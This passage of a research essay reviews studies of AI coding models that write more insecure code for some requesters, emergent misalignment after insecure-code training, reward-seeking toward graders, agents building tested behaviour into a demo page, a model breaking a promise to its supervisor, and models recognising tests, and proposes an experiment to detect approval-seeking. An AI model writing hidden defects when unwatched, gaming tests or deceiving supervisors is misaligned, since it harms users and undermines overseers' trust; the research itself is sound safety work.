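CrowdStrike says in its summary that such topics made severe vulnerabilities "up to 50%" more likely. This is a relative increase, equal to at most 9.5 percentage points over the 19% baseline. The Tibet figure is 8.2 points above the baseline, a relative increase of about 43%. Most of the programs for the Tibetan control system still had no severe vulnerabilities.

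Even that figure may exaggerate the typical effect. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a newsletter on the national security site Lawfare, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out particularly bad results. The company gives the rate for one very specific scenario but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong, or Tibet without the control system.

The numbers partly support this objection. Each configuration had 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If we treat the responses as independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time in a single comparison. But CrowdStrike compared 120 configurations with the baseline, so we should expect three or four such gaps even if the added phrases had no effect. The Tibet prompt also adds both an industrial control system and a location, and without a figure for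 industrial control systems elsewhere, we can't tell how much of the increase comes from Tibet. The finding that several politically sensitive names had significant effects is stronger evidence, but CrowdStrike doesn't publish the rates behind it.

In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for a whole application, a website for a Uyghur community. The model wrote one with a sign-up form, a database of users and an administration page. It all worked, but the program never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the administration page and see the users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe vulnerabilities every time. The model's websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones. This comparison is suggestive, but CrowdStrike gives no defect rate for the fan club websites.

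CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike thinks training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with something negative. The model would then behave worse in general when such a name appears, including in its code. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code.

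If the effect is real, a model's defect rate can depend on who the code is for, which neither simple copying nor a simple lack of skill would predict. But the effect isn't evidence of approval-seeking, because an engineer in Tibet can read code as well as an engineer anywhere else. A model that took care only where the requester could see would also have avoided visible mistakes, yet in one of CrowdStrike's examples, a payment program for a Tibetan financial institution wasn't valid PHP code, although the model described it as following best practices.

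### Training on insecure code that nobody asked for

The idea that a model might learn to "behave negatively" in general comes from *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues. They trained models further on a narrow set of bad examples and found that the models then behaved badly in unrelated conversations. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe the original experiment, which compared three sets of training examples:

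| Training set | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Bad behaviour elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary code | Insecure code, with no warning | Yes |
| Secure | The same ordinary code | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code, for a legitimate purpose such as teaching | The same insecure code as in the first set | No |

After training on the first set, models including OpenAI's GPT-4o praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although the training examples contained only code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen coding models.

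The first and third sets contain the same code, so the code alone can't explain the difference in later behaviour. The sets differ in whether the user knows that the code is insecure. Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching examples did no harm because an assistant could write such code without bad intentions. An assistant that gives insecure code to somebody who asked for ordinary code seems more likely to mean harm. On this reading, the model learned what kind of assistant would write these answers, and concealment helped make that assistant look bad.

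This doesn't show that ordinary assistants conceal flaws. In the experiment, the researchers chose the insecure answers and trained the model to give them, which made it behave badly in general. The vulnerabilities in an ordinary assistant's code can come from any of the causes already discussed. If they came from a similar disposition to harm users, we would expect some of it to appear in other conversations. But Dubiński and colleagues found no misaligned answers from GPT-4o before any extra training, even though it often writes insecure code. This is only weak evidence against malice as the usual cause, because they used just eight questions.

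Later work also shows that a model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious, so two models with similar defect rates can have very different attitudes to their users. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the educational set write insecure code about as often as models trained on the insecure set.

The contrast between the sets is weaker than it first seemed. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational set and asked it general questions, such as what it thought about gender roles, and it gave almost no misaligned answers. When they put the same questions inside text about preparing materials for a class, which resembled the training examples, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost none in either case. The educational set had apparently taught GPT-4.1 some misaligned behaviour, which appeared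 mainly in contexts similar to the training examples. In GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3% even with the added text.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models in which the educational set also caused significantly more misalignment than no extra training, though less than the insecure set. In the paper's own experiments, neither set consistently caused more misalignment than the other. Disclosure seems to reduce misalignment in some models, but it doesn't reliably prevent it.

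Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the comparison between insecure and secure code on a larger scale. They point out that the original paper's headline figure of 20% came from eight questions chosen for their interesting answers. On the 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 new prompts and confirmed the effect in GPT-4o. The largest increase, 23 percentage points, was on a test of deception. They suggest that the model may treat giving people insecure code without telling them as a form of deception.

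Only two of the 12 open models tested became misaligned in both of their training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). In the runs where misalignment occurred, the models had learned on average 93% of the insecure-coding task before they showed any significant misalignment, so stopping training early could often prevent it.

It is uncertain whether a model's susceptibility is related to its size. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models, using several sets of harmful training examples, and found no clear relationship. The two newest models, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible.

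Ordinary training data contains some insecure code mixed with much more harmless text, and Dubiński and colleagues tested a similar mixture. They trained GPT-4o on a set of examples that was one-fifth insecure code and four-fifths helpful conversations. The model behaved almost perfectly on ordinary questions, but when the instructions told it to format its answers as Python code, 22.3% of them were misaligned. Bad behaviour can evidently stay confined to contexts that look like programming, so tests with general questions would miss it. However, ordinary models learn from public code mostly as text to predict, not as answers an assistant gave to a trusting user.

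### Studies that state the requester's expertise

An obvious way to test for a difference between requesters is to tell the model who is asking. An early attempt was Elgedawy, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Ocassionally Secure*. They played a web developer who asked four chatbots for nine parts of an online shop, such as user registration and a product search. In half of the trials, the developer also said that writing secure code was very important to them. These are the numbers of vulnerabilities that the researchers found by hand in the working programs:

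| Chatbot | Ordinary developer | Developer who cares about security |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 18 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 17 | 12 |
| Bard | 22 | 15 |
| Gemini | 12 | 20 |

Both versions of the developer had a computer science degree and two years of experience, so they were equally able to check the code. The security-minded version also made specific requests, such as a secure way to store passwords. The comparison therefore measured the effect of a security reminder. Gemini wrote six working programs for the ordinary developer and seven for the security-minded one, so its increase isn't just due to writing more of them. But with so few programs, the increase could easily be chance. The chatbots date from late 2023, and the researchers kept asking for revisions until the program worked or they became too frustrated to continue.

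*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reports that, on questions outside programming, three models answered less accurately when the user appeared to have little education. The drop was clearest on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. When one of the models, Anthropic's Claude, refused to answer these users, its language was often condescending or mocking.

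This could happen because a model has learned to associate less educated people with mistaken beliefs and reproduces those beliefs. Approval-seeking could also explain it, since a less educated person may be less likely to notice a wrong answer. The condescension fits the first explanation better, because mocking users is a poor way to win their approval.

*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of code. It gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B the same 1,055 programming puzzles with different descriptions of the developer they were assisting. The 18 descriptions combined three nationalities, three genders and two levels of experience (a junior developer with one year and a senior developer with seven). A nineteenth version had no description.

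The developer's experience came up in Gemini's reasoning or answer in 53% of cases, and in GPT-OSS-120B's in 31%. Averaged over the other traits, Gemini solved 65.4% of puzzles for juniors and 66.5% for seniors. Approval-seeking isn't an obvious explanation for this small gap, because a person who tests a wrong answer properly will see that it is wrong.

Gemini's code for juniors also scored lower on an index of maintainability, averaging about 68 points compared with 72.5 for seniors and 75.6 with no description. Approval-seeking could in principle explain the difference, because beginners often can't judge how easy code is to maintain. But the index also depends on the number of lines, and Gemini often added text in the developer's native language, which the researchers say may have affected the scores. GPT-OSS-120B's scores didn't differ significantly.

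Gupta and colleagues found no systematic pattern in the security of either model's code. This is weak evidence about hidden defects, because even a model that was much more careless with beginners would have had few chances to introduce them in these puzzles. The puzzles are like those in programming contests, where a program typically reads some numbers and prints an answer, without handling passwords, databases or untrusted files. The scanner flagged only 40 possible problems in about 20,000 programs by Gemini, all of low severity. It flagged 916 in 16,117 programs by GPT-OSS-120B, and 908 of those were of low severity.

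A search found no experiment that varied only whether the requester could check the code. The requester's stated experience is a poor substitute, because a junior developer may read every line or have a security team to do it, while a senior one may deploy an agent's code unread. A model might also respond to the word "junior" by writing simpler code and explaining more, without considering what the person could check.

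## An experiment that would separate the explanations

An experiment that varies only whether the requester can check the code needs no new technology, since benchmarks already supply tasks with hidden tests. Keeping everything else the same is difficult, because most ways of telling an agent that somebody will check its work also give it other information.

### Tasks with one defect of each kind

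Suppose a small shop asks for a web page where customers can download their invoices, and leaves two requirements unstated. The first is that customers should get only their own invoices, so the program has to check who owns an invoice before sending it. Without this check, a customer who changes 1041 to 1042 in the web address gets another customer's invoice. The second is that long invoices should continue on a second page, because otherwise the download loses its last items. The shop would notice the missing items as soon as somebody opened a long invoice, but it could operate for years without noticing the missing ownership check.

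Each task in the experiment would have a pair like this, with one possible hidden defect and, for comparison, one possible visible defect. If the promise of a check made an agent more careful in general, both kinds of defect should become rarer. An approval-seeking agent should mainly reduce the hidden ones.

The comparison is fair only if both defects are equally hard to avoid. To match them, researchers could state each requirement outright in a trial run, count how often the model meets it, and keep the pairs with similar success rates and amounts of code. They should also have people try the faulty programs to confirm which defects are hidden.

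Avoiding the hidden defect should take some effort, because even an approval-seeking model might add a protection that takes none. LSCBench would be a good source of tasks because, according to Wu and colleagues, the repair in its median scenario involves 18 lines of code. Researchers would have to add a visible defect to each scenario and write a test for it. They should leave out weaknesses that models almost never avoid, such as information exposure, because a defect rate near 100% has little room to rise.

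### The same request, checked and unchecked

Every request would contain the same sentence asking for secure code, followed by one of two endings:

- Checked: "The shop has a security engineer, who will read all of the code before release."
- Unchecked: "The shop had a security engineer, who has left, so nobody will read the code before release."

Both endings mention a security engineer, so they are about equally strong as security reminders. On SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues similarly kept one general reminder in every condition and added the more specific hints after it. The rest of the request has to be identical, because Wang and colleagues found that vaguer wording alone led to more vulnerabilities in Python, Java and C/C++.

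The engineer should read all of the code, whatever the agent says about it. If the engineer looked only at risks the agent had mentioned, an approval-seeking agent could do well by mentioning none. A similar effect appears in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), which studied models that report which factors influenced a decision, under different rules for auditing the reports. When a factor's chance of an audit rose with the weight the model gave it, models tended to leave out more of the factors that mattered. The paper treats these results only as evidence of the direction of the effect.

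Agents that can run code will also find many visible defects by trying out the program, whatever their target is. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) measured how much access to tests can matter. Two coding agents rebuilt a data table for web pages in a different programming framework and delivered it as a reusable library. Without access to the 222 hidden tests, the agents' versions passed between 148 and 189. In the 11 runs where an agent used the tests while working, its version passed 221 or 222.

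The tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In seven of those 11 runs, the agent had built some of the tested behaviour directly into the page, and the corresponding part of the library was missing or unused. In those runs, the agent had improved the tested behaviour without fully delivering what the requester had asked for. This is the closest existing result to the proposed experiment, but it comes from a single task unrelated to security. The agents could also see from the test results what to work on, so the experiment changed more than whether somebody would check.

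The proposed experiment therefore needs two more arms, again one checked and one unchecked, in which the agent can write files but can't run anything. In these arms, the agent can avoid both kinds of defect only by thinking ahead.

### The measure and its margin of error

The measure compares how much the promise of a check changes each kind of defect:

effect = (hidden rate unchecked − hidden rate checked) − (visible rate unchecked − visible rate checked).

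Here is an example with invented rates:

| Defect | Unchecked | Checked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Visible | 20% | 18% | 2 points |

The effect is 20 − 2 = 18 percentage points. If the model had been more careful with everything, the two differences would be about equal and the effect close to zero. A negative effect would mean that the model protected the requester more when nobody else was going to look.

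The standard error shows how much this figure would typically vary by chance. With 400 tasks per arm, and treating the four rates as independent, it is

√[(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.82) ÷ 400] ≈ 0.044,

or 4.4 points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the true effect would probably lie between 9 and 27 points. With 100 tasks per arm, the standard error is 8.9 points and the range runs from about 1 to 35, which barely excludes zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of only 5 points, researchers would need roughly 2,500 tasks per arm.

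Running the same tasks in both arms could make the estimate more precise. But researchers shouldn't count several versions of one scenario, such as the three sizes in LSCBench, as independent tasks.

*SecDrift* (2026) tested whether naming an industry in the request changes how secure the code is, and found no consistent effect. But its baseline had only 235 samples, too few to rule out a small effect, and its scanner missed flaws. When people checked 90 programs the scanner had passed, drawn from six categories, they found flaws in 26.7% of them, including 14 of the 15 checked for cross-site scripting. Missing the same share of flaws in every arm makes a real difference look smaller, so the experiment should replay attacks against the running program.

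Percentage points can also mislead when one of the rates is close to zero. Suppose the visible rate fell from 4% to 2% instead of from 20% to 18%. The effect would still be 18 points, but the promised check would have halved the visible defects. The odds of a hidden defect would have fallen by a factor of 2.25 and the odds of a visible one by a factor of 2.04, which looks much more like general care. Researchers should report the result in both percentage points and odds. The arms where the agent can't run code also help, because visible defects should be more common in them.

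### What each explanation predicts

The promised audit is one of five changes researchers could make to otherwise identical tasks. The table shows how each change should affect hidden defects, or the agent's ability to find them, if only one explanation were true.

| Change | Copying | Lack of knowledge or skill | Only what was asked | Approval-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security reminder | Some reduction, if careful code follows such comments in the training data | Little change | Large reduction | Large reduction, if the reminder suggests that somebody will check |
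| Promised audit, with security mentioned equally | No change | No change | No change | Large reduction in hidden defects, little change in visible ones |
| Insecure neighbouring code | Large increase | Some increase, if the model relies on examples | Little change, unless the request says to follow the project's style | Little change, and least before an audit |
| Request for self-review | Finds many of its flaws | Misses most of its flaws | Finds and repairs many | Finds many, and reports them more readily if a reviewer would find them anyway |
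| Security added to the training reward | Safe patterns gradually replace unsafe ones | Gradual improvement as the model learns | Improvement, if the model learns to treat security as part of every job | Fast improvement, mainly in flaws the grader can detect |

Only the promised audit separates approval-seeking from the other three explanations. The security reminder that helped GPT-5.6-Sol on LSCBench, for example, can't do this.

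Combining the other changes with the audit would make them more informative. Researchers could repeat Sun and colleagues' experiment on neighbouring code with and without a promised audit. If agents copied the neighbouring flaws equally often in both cases, the copying would have little to do with whether they expected scrutiny. If the audit mostly stopped it, copying would explain where the flaws came from, and the lack of scrutiny would explain why the agents left them in.

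For self-review, researchers should ask the question in a separate copy of the conversation, as Sun and colleagues did, and include safe programs to count false alarms. Reading the model's written reasoning can't replace asking, because a model can mention security and still write insecure code. *SecReason* (2026) found security terms in the reasoning of six models in 17% to 67% of the cases where their code failed the security tests on CWEval. The terms were usually at least as common when the code was secure.

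The tests used to measure security should be separate from those used to compute the training reward. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports that during reinforcement learning, apparent progress on security can diverge from how often the model's code is both functional and secure on tests kept out of training. Either approval-seeking or learning a few narrow fixes would produce this pattern. To tell the two apart, researchers could inform the model that the grader now checks for a new type of flaw and see whether it avoids that flaw more often before any training on it.

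### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Even a carefully worded request tells the model about the audit directly, and the model might suspect a test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe a way round this problem. The work is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Their full paper is the study of reward-seeking described earlier, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The method has four steps:

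1. The researchers choose two ways of writing code that are equally good. For example, a Python program can build a list with an ordinary loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension.
2. A language model writes thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. They claim that the automatic grader used in training prefers comprehensions, while users prefer loops. None of them shows an AI acting on these preferences.
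3. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
4. Both copies get the same coding tasks, and the researchers count how often each one uses comprehensions.

The result is the

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops − rate when the preferences are reversed.

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The second authority is needed because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that users share it and follow it for their sake, as happened in preliminary experiments. For most of their results, Højmark and colleagues compare odds instead of percentages, so that changes are still visible when rates are near 0% or 100%.

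The method was tested on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified each model's target. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. This may be partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints, versions of the model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python tasks, but the evidence was mixed on the agentic coding exercises, which are closer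 to the tasks in this experiment.

The most striking result came from a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise: grader rewards honesty |
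|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The method also detected reward hacking. Redwood Research supplied a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests. This version's average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a similar pair based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

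These results show that a model's code and honesty can depend on what it believes the grader wants. They come from one training run, mostly on short tasks, and the o3 checkpoints lacked the safety training that a released model would have. The coding features were also stylistic, so any capable model could change them, whereas a model may lack the skill to write a particular security protection.

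### Two versions for code security

To adapt the method to the question of who can check the code, researchers could invent two companies, Arvel and Tornby. In the documents for one copy of the model, security engineers at Arvel read every program before release, and nobody at Tornby can read code. The documents for the other copy swap the companies. The researchers would then ask for a program for Arvel or Tornby, identifying the company only by name and not mentioning a reviewer.

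The checked and unchecked companies are swapped between the two copies, so any effect of the names cancels out. Both copies also read the same amount about security. Researchers could then calculate the effect on hidden and visible defects as before.

A second version would test whether the model follows the training grader or the user. One copy of the model would learn that the grader attacks every program while users mainly want short code, and another copy would learn the reverse. The first copy should write safer code if the model follows the grader, and the second should if it follows users. If the defects come from copying or lack of skill, there should be no difference.

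Both versions depend on the model recalling the invented facts while it works. Højmark and colleagues found that models could often state an implanted fact when asked directly but didn't always use it in a complex task. If researchers find no effect, the reason could be that the model didn't recall who employs the engineers during the task. They should therefore first confirm that it can use this fact in similar work, for example by asking it to list who has to approve a change before release.

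### Before and after reinforcement learning

If the experiment found approval-seeking, researchers could investigate its source by running the same tasks on checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. An increase in the effect from 3 points to 18 (again invented figures) would suggest that reinforcement learning had produced most of it. If the effect was already 18 points beforehand, researchers would have to look at earlier stages, such as training on people's judgements.

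The raw rate of hidden defects would be much less informative. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulated a simple model rewarded only for the quality of its actions. A trait that earned no reward still became more common when it tended to occur in good actions, and less common when it tended to occur in bad ones. Insecure code could become more common in the same way if it happened to pass more functional tests.

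In the simulation, a trait could not spread unless some action displayed it. So if a checkpoint never writes a particular protection, reward alone can't make it start. This is another reason to use tasks where the model sometimes succeeds.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework might show how much of a change in the frequency of hidden defects came from the reward for passing tests. But it requires training checkpoints, and outsiders would need the developer's cooperation to get them, as Apollo had from OpenAI.

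### What could still mislead

A model may recognise the experiment as a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of 746 test sessions and real ones. Given a random test session and a random real one, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers asked the models directly, so this measures whether they can recognise a test, not how often they do so unprompted while working.

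Recognising a test can also affect a model's behaviour. The blogger cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the transcripts, internal readings linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little or nothing about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

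If the model recognized that it was being tested, this would probably hide approval-seeking. A model that suspected a test in every arm would expect somebody to inspect its code even when the request said nobody would, so the checked and unchecked rates would move closer together. An effect near zero would then be ambiguous. A large positive effect would be harder to dismiss, unless one ending of the request looked more like a test than the other. Researchers could check for this by asking separate copies of the model whether each request came from a test.

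Researchers could also make the tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, used records of the institute's own work with Claude Code. Because the tasks and surroundings were real, it could separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. Building an invoice page is an ordinary enough task, so most of the work would be making the project and its files look real.

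A conscientious worker may also take more care before an audit, perhaps because the audit suggests that the program is important or because the worker wants to save the reviewer's time. An experimenter could choose one of two files at random and tell the model that the engineer will read only that file. Extra care because the program seems important should improve both files, while approval-seeking should improve mainly the file that the engineer will read. A model that served the requester's interests might even take more care over the file that the engineer won't read. But wanting to save the reviewer's time would also favour the inspected file, so this variation can't fully distinguish that motive from approval-seeking.

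Another arm could raise the stakes without promising a check, for instance by telling the model that the program will hold medical records and that nobody will review the code. A conscientious model should take more care over security because of the records, whereas an approval-seeking one has little reason to.

Several explanations may also hold at once, and a positive result would not show that approval-seeking causes most hidden defects. In the invented example, 40% of the programs still had a hidden defect when the agent expected a security engineer to read everything. The 18-point effect is less than a third of the 60% unchecked rate, so copying, lack of skill and literal reading could still account for most of the defects.
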